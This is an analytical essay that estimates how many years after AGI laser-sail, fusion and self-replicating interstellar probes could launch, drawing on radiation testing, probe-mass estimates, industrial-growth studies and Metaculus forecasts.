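In 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control the Deep Space 1 probe. During the test, two parts of the program each waited for the other and the software stopped. Ground tests had never produced the fault because it depended on precise timing. In 1997 researchers had found the same type of mistake elsewhere in the program with software that examines every possible order of events. AGI could apply that method to all of a probe's software, which should eliminate many faults of this kind before launch.

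Some faults depend on how the hardware and software interact. *Compendium of NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's Recent Radiation Effects Test Results* (2024) describes a test in which drivers, the programs that control attached devices, affected a computer's reliability under radiation even when nobody was using the devices. The testers found this by running the whole system in a radiation beam, and a simulation of the processor alone would have missed it.

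The hardest faults to simulate are those that depend on properties nobody has measured. In 2024, months before the launch of NASA's Europa Clipper, engineers learned that some of its transistors might fail at a lower radiation dose than their manufacturers had specified. A simulation based on the specified dose would have shown no problem. Engineers tested transistors day and night for four months and found that the damage would partly heal between passes through Jupiter's radiation, so the launch went ahead. AGI could have planned those tests faster, but it would still have needed irradiated transistors and time to see whether they healed.

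### How heavy is a human-level AI?

*Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) gives one of the few engineering estimates for a probe with human-level AI. Hein assumed the probe would need 10²⁰ calculations a second, an estimate of the human brain's computing power. He estimated the power requirement at 1 megawatt to 100 gigawatts, depending on future progress, and based his design for 2050 on 100 megawatts.

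The middle column below keeps Hein's 10²⁰ calculations but uses boards like Nvidia's 2022 H100. Each board is assumed to weigh a kilogram, use 700 watts and do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The last column assumes an AI that needs only one H100, as Denain and Ho suggest.

| | Hein's design for 2050 | Same computing with H100 boards | One H100 board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 100 megawatts | 70 megawatts | 700 watts |
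| Computer | 40 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 1 kg |
| Radiators | 100 tonnes | 70 tonnes | 0.7 kg |
| Solar cells | 100 tonnes | 70 tonnes | 0.7 kg |
| Other parts | 20 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 0.5 kg |
| Total | 260 tonnes | 290 tonnes | 2.9 kg |

(Hein's own table prints the total as 260,000 tonnes, but his parts add up to 260.)

A 2022 chip therefore comes close to what Hein expected for 2050. The comparison makes the chip look somewhat better than it is, because AI chips are rated on less precise calculations than the supercomputer he started from, and the boards don't include racks or cables. Other chips use even less power per operation. EdgeCortix's first SAKURA chip, which NASA (2024) tested with protons, does 40 trillion operations a second on 10 to 12 watts. At that rate, 10²⁰ operations a second would take 25 to 30 megawatts.

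Better software could reduce the probe's mass far more than better chips could. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ calculations a second instead of 10²⁰, the probe is 100,000 times lighter, so this assumption affects the estimate more than anything else.

Hein's mass estimates for the radiators and solar cells may also be too low. He assumed a kilogram of each per kilowatt, while a recent Starlink satellite weighs about 20 kilograms for each kilowatt its panels produce. At that ratio, the one-board probe would weigh 14 kilograms, which is still a tiny fraction of the Daedalus payload but thousands of times too heavy for Starshot's sail.

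Power is also scarce between the stars. Hein's probe switches its AI off during the cruise because it has no sunlight. A 45-kilogram nuclear battery like Perseverance's produces about 110 watts when new, enough to run one H100 about a sixth of the time. A simple radiation-hardened computer could monitor the ship continuously and turn on the AI only when something went wrong.

### How long after AGI?

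AGI would speed up software most, because thousands of copies can fly simulated missions at once. Fault diagnosis and chip design would also become much faster. Fabrication, radiation exposure and time in flight would change least. HPSC, for example, took about 35 months to design and had spent another 15 in fabrication and testing by late October 2026. If AGI had finished the design in two months, the same work would have taken 17 months instead of 50, making it about three times faster.

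For a complete spacecraft, the longest chain might look like this:

| Step | Fast (years) | Middle (years) | Slow (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the first chips | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Test them and make corrected versions | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Build and test the spacecraft | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fly it unattended in deep space | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for life tests to finish | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **2** | **4** | **12** |

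The life tests start as soon as the final chips are ready. Eight-month oven tests would finish before the flight, but testing for the slowest kinds of wear takes almost eight years, which explains the extra wait in the slow case.

A reasonable estimate is that radiation-tolerant electronics and autonomy would take 3 to 10 years to mature after AGI. Long-lived electronics are possible, since both Voyagers still work after 49 years. But their computers are very simple, and people on Earth have helped them through many faults. Modern chips have much finer wiring, which can wear out sooner.

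A successful one-year flight would also be weak evidence that a probe will last for 50 years. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a probe has a 90 per cent chance of surviving random faults for 50 years would require about 1,400 probes to fly for a year without a loss. Mass production could make such a test affordable if each probe weighed only a few kilograms, but the test would not reveal parts that wear out later, such as in the tenth year.

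## Combining the estimates into one schedule

An interstellar probe needs several technologies at once, so the separate estimates don't yet give a launch date. To estimate one, an analyst has to decide which technologies the mission needs and which could replace one another, then allow time to make them work together.

### The slowest part and the quicker alternative

If a mission needs every technology on a list, it can't fly until the last one is ready. Engineers then have to join the parts and test the whole craft:

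**mission date = latest date among the technologies needed + integration + full-system test**

Where either of two technologies would do, only the earlier date goes into the formula.

For example, the middle estimate for building and aligning a laser launcher is 11.5 years after AGI. If only a fusion plant could power it and the plant took 14 years, the launcher would sit unused for two and a half years. If solar panels could power it after four years, it could start as soon as it was built, and faster progress in fusion would not make the launch any earlier.

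Integration takes time because parts that work alone can interfere with one another. A beam that can push a bare sail may overheat a chip attached to the sail. Engineers can start integration early by agreeing on weights, voltages and data formats, but they can't finish testing the full system until every part is ready.

### Four even chances

Suppose a mission needs four technologies, each with a 50 per cent chance of being ready within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that all four are ready by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If either all four are ready or none is, the chance is 50 per cent. With independent technologies, each would need an 84 per cent chance to give the mission a 50 per cent chance. A mission therefore usually takes longer than the typical time for its slowest technology.

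AGI makes the timelines of the four technologies partly dependent on each other because all four would use the same AI workforce, robots and simulation methods. If robots turn out to be hard to build, the laser array, the fusion plant and the lunar factory will all be late. But each technology also has problems of its own. For example, an unstable plasma could delay the fusion plant without affecting whether a lunar factory can make good bearings.

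A simple model includes both effects. Suppose there is an even chance that robots and simulations work well soon after AGI. If they do, each technology has an 80 per cent chance of being ready in ten years, and if they don't, it has a 20 per cent chance. Each technology still has a 50 per cent chance overall, and the chance that all four are ready is:

**0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 21 per cent**

| Chance within ten years | Independent | Partly dependent | Stand or fall together |
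|---|---|---|---|
| All four technologies are ready | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| At least one of two alternatives is ready | 75% | 66% | 50% |

Dependence between the technologies therefore helps a mission that needs all of them, but it makes a backup less valuable. The technologies could also compete for resources. For example, a government that gave most of its robots to the laser array would delay the lunar factory.

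### How industrial growth affects testing

A larger industry can build more test stands and prototypes. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how physical production might grow after AGI in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Better instructions, better-run companies and office workers who move to manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold, even without better robots.
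2. Robots replace the workers. Robot factories build more robots, whose number might double in about a year at first.
3. Nanotechnology takes over much of production. Very small machines build larger things, and output could eventually double in days or weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar say that some kinds of research may not speed up until this growth has begun, because researchers will lack the physical infrastructure for their experiments. Laser launchers and fusion rockets are good examples, since some of their faults appear only at full size.

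The one-year doubling time for robots is a rough estimate, and the same paper also gives "a few years", which would make testing expand more slowly. A programme with enough robots to run 10 test stands could run 80 stands after three years if the number of robots doubled every year, but would need nine years if it doubled every three.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes a more detailed estimate from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He calculates that if machines did all the work and all spare output went into more capacity, physical output would double roughly every year without any new technology. If half the output went into new capacity, output would double every 20 months.

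The start would be slower because today's economy makes too few machine tools and robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two more to double again. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, he finds that energy production could not double within the first two years after full automation, even if the economy reinvested everything it could. Production of machinery and metals could double within months.

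These figures depend on full automation. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The comment is fair, because Binder assumes AI that can do human work and control robots well.

Growth adds test stands, which shortens the wait for one but not the tests themselves. If twelve engine designs each need a year of testing, testing them all takes six years with two stands and one year with 12 or more. But if engineers test them in four rounds of three, because each round depends on the results of the last, they need at least four years however many stands they have.

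A high-priority space programme might not have to wait for the whole economy to grow, since its test stands would use only a small part of national output. But the lasers alone for a full-size laser array would cost $10 trillion at today's prices, so industrial growth could determine when the first full-size test takes place.

The time it takes to build factories also limits how fast output can grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder estimates that production methods suited to cheap robot labour could cut output's doubling time to four to eight months. As output doubles faster, construction time becomes a greater constraint, and making machines more productive does less to speed growth.

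### Three schedules

The schedules below start at AGI and cover three missions: a gram-scale probe pushed by lasers, a fusion ship that flies past its target, and a probe that can land and build a complete copy of itself. The results are illustrative calculations from the inputs listed here, not published forecasts.

- **Laser launcher:** 5, 11.5 or 28 years to build and align, from the earlier estimates. Solar panels and the grid charge its batteries, so the launcher doesn't wait for fusion.
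- **Fusion ship:** 12 years in the fast case, with four for the fuel pellets, three for a small engine in space and five for the ship. The middle case doubles these times and the slow case quadruples them.
- **Electronics and autonomy:** 2, 4 or 12 years, alongside the other work.
- **Lunar factory:** 5, 11 or 25 years to reach 95 per cent closure. Making the last 5 per cent locally takes another 2, 5 or 15 years, and two more rounds of copying take 2, 4 or 10. The total is 9, 20 or 50 years, also alongside the other work.
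- **Integration:** 0.5, 1 or 2 years for the laser probe, twice as long for the fusion ship and four times as long for the self-replicating probe. These are assumptions, since nobody has built anything comparable.

| Mission | Step | Fast (years) | Middle (years) | Slow (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser probe | Build and align the launcher | 5 | 11.5 | 28 |
| | Join the sail and electronics | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
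| | Launch until one probe reports from 550 astronomical units | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| | **Total** | **5.75** | **13** | **32** |
| Fusion ship | Develop the engine and build the ship | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| | Join the ship's systems | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | Fire the engine until the ship passes a tenth of light speed | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| | **Total** | **16.4** | **29.4** | **58.8** |
| Self-replicating probe | Complete the fusion ship's flight | 16.4 | 29.4 | 58.8 |
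| | Fit a seed factory and a brake | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| | Let the seed build a complete new probe | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| | **Total** | **28.4** | **53.4** | **116.8** |

The slow fusion case includes two full flights, because the first fails near the end. A second ship is already waiting, so the failure adds only the 3.4 years of firing.

The fusion ship doesn't need the lunar factory if rockets can launch it from Earth in pieces. A 53,000-tonne ship would take about 530 launches of 100 tonnes each, or two a week for five years. SpaceX launched Starship only five times in 2025. The schedule also assumes a deuterium engine, because mining helium-3 at Jupiter would add many years.

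The last step for the self-replicating probe takes so long because the seed has to build a starship as well as another factory. If a 100-tonne factory doubles nine times, it becomes 512 factories, which can make about 51,000 tonnes of equipment and fuel in the next copying period. The whole step therefore takes ten periods of one, two or five years each. Growing the factories while the first fusion ship was still flying would cut the fast case from 28 years to about 19, but no seed would have gone through the whole process from landing to launch.

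The fast totals are unlikely because they require every step to go fast. If each of three independent steps had a one-in-five chance of going that fast, all three would go that fast less than 1 per cent of the time. The middle totals are not medians, because they leave out much of the risk that one step runs very late.

The totals exclude travel time. The laser probe would take 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri, and its signal would take more than four years to reach Earth. In the middle case, the first pictures would arrive about 61 years after AGI.

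### What other forecasters expect

Few people have published estimates of how long after AGI these missions would happen, so the closest comparisons are forecasts of related events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* and Jgalt (2020) asked *Will a von Neumann probe be launched before 2050?* A Dyson swarm is a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun, like the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, and a von Neumann probe is a self-replicating spacecraft.

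JordanStone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, forecasts how long a swarm would take to build in the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. Özkural's *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Simulation Probes for Interstellar Expeditions* (2018) reviews the problems engineers would have to solve to launch an AI-guided probe within a century. Centauri Dreams discusses a timeline in which AGI and the first Starshot-like probes both arrive around 2060.

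| Forecaster | Forecast | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Near-light-speed craft a year or two after a vast superhuman AI workforce starts work | Building and testing take very little time |
| JordanStone | A Dyson swarm takes 20 to 60 years, starting between 2035 and 2060 | How fast machines in space copy themselves |
| Metaculus users, on will_aldred's question | 0.3% chance that a Dyson swarm is under construction five years after AGI | How soon industry moves into space |
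| Metaculus users, on Jgalt's question | 10% chance of a self-replicating probe by 2050 | When AGI arrives, and how much the probe must make itself |
| Özkural | An AI-guided interstellar probe within 100 years | Progress in both propulsion and AGI |

The two Metaculus figures date from November 2025, when 46 people had answered the first question and 83 the second. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 0.8 per cent chance that a new craft would overtake Voyager 1 within five years of AGI. A laser probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would overtake it in less than two weeks. But even the fast schedule takes 5.75 years to finish the launcher and its tests, so a very low chance is reasonable.

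Another Metaculus forecast is much harder to believe. Users gave fusion a 20 per cent chance of supplying more than a tenth of the world's energy within five years of AGI. Their median forecast for the world's energy use by then was 422,000 terawatt-hours a year. Supplying a tenth of that would take about 48,000 fusion plants of 100 megawatts each. The fast estimate for the first mature plant is 4.5 years, even if SPARC succeeds before AGI.

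*‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, a post by a Metaculus employee, recommends looking at how forecasters reason about certain long-term questions before giving their numbers much weight. That advice suits these questions because few people answered them and nobody can check the answers soon.

The estimates differ partly because they start from different dates. In 2026, Metaculus users expected about 28 months between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence. If Cotra's year or two starts near the end of that period, her forecast falls roughly three to four years after weak AGI. That would still be faster than any schedule above, even though her forecast is for a far more demanding craft.

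### The assumptions that divide them

**The speed of robotics** affects construction most. In the laser schedule, building the full array takes 2 years in the fast case and 12 in the slow one, which accounts for 10 of the 26 years between the two totals. Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon robots could run industry, so their views also imply different launch dates.

Which tests a team can skip depends on how powerful its simulations are. If engineers trusted their simulations enough to skip the small laser array, the middle case would fall from 13 years to 10. But if the full array then had a fault that took two and a half years to correct, they would have saved only six months. More computing would not settle the disagreement over how far simulation can replace testing, but forecasters could settle some of it by checking how often today's simulations correctly predict the results of new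 experiments.

Extra design rounds delay large craft far more than small ones. If the only fusion ship failed near the end of its first firing, the team would need five years to build another, one to integrate its systems and 3.4 to fire it again, which would raise the fast case from 16 years to about 26. After a failed laser launch, the team could try another sail the next day. Estimates for fusion ships will therefore differ most between forecasters who expect AGI to get every design right the first time and those who doubt it.

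Early nanotechnology would change the estimate for the self-replicating probe most. If each copying period took a day instead of a year, the seed's ten periods would take ten days, and the fast case would fall from 28 years to about 18. The fusion ship would account for nearly all of the remaining time. A replicator weighing a gram or less might not need the fusion ship, since it could ride on a laser sail, but it would still need a way to stop.

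Smaller machines might give some of this speed without nanotechnology. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that machines a fifth of the usual size could double in about five weeks, because many processes run faster at smaller scales. He lists exceptions, including ovens and electric motors, and a lunar factory would need many of both.

The comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* show how much copying speed matters. One reader imagines a million-tonne colony that grows to roughly the mass of Mercury, which takes about 47 doublings. The growth takes four years if the colony doubles every month, but if it doubles every year it takes 47 years, which is within JordanStone's range.

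JordanStone agrees that collectors might take only days or weeks to make, but suspects that a scarce material, such as argon for thrusters, could limit growth. Another reader objects that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Both objections matter because a doubling time applies only to a factory that already works.

### Common mistakes

#### Using economic growth to date a technology

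A forecast of economic growth is not enough to estimate when a space technology will mature. If the economy doubled every year, as in Binder's calculation, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, but he holds technology fixed, so it would still have no starships. Slower growth doesn't rule out progress in a particular technology either. Metaculus users expect world GDP to be growing by 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI, but a small, well-funded laser programme could succeed even in a slowly growing economy. An estimate also has to include something specific to the technology, or the same growth rate would give the same date for a fusion rocket and a better battery.

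#### Taking a demonstration for a mature system

In the middle laser schedule, a small array pushes the first sails in orbit after about five years. News reports might reasonably call that the first laser-driven spacecraft, but a probe that has passed its full-system test is still eight years away. A forecast should therefore specify whether it dates the demonstration or the mature system, since words such as "achieved" and "possible" often leave this unclear.

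#### Leaving out integration

A forecast that gives a mission the same date as its slowest part has probably left out integration and the final test. For the fusion ship, engine work and construction add up to 12 years, but the ship would pass a tenth of the speed of light more than four years later, after the team had joined its systems and fired the engine. The gap is much larger for the self-replicating probe, whose factory reaches full closure after 7 years in the fast case, while the complete probe takes 28.

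#### Treating today's delays as physical limits

A customer may wait years for a large transformer or turbine because other orders come first. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leaves out such backlogs and counts only production time. It also leaves out regulatory delays and assumes that AGI could match the fastest construction times on record. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives the example of Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build, while most factories take one to two years.

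Some waits remain even with unlimited money and robots. Binder's examples include waiting for concrete to harden, heat-resistant linings to cure, and living things to grow. To identify such waits, a forecaster can imagine that one project immediately gets all the money, equipment and approvals it needs. Any delay that disappears came from a queue, a budget or a rule, and AGI might shorten it. If a delay remains, the forecaster has to explain which new process or test would replace the slow one, and how long engineers would need to show that the replacement works.
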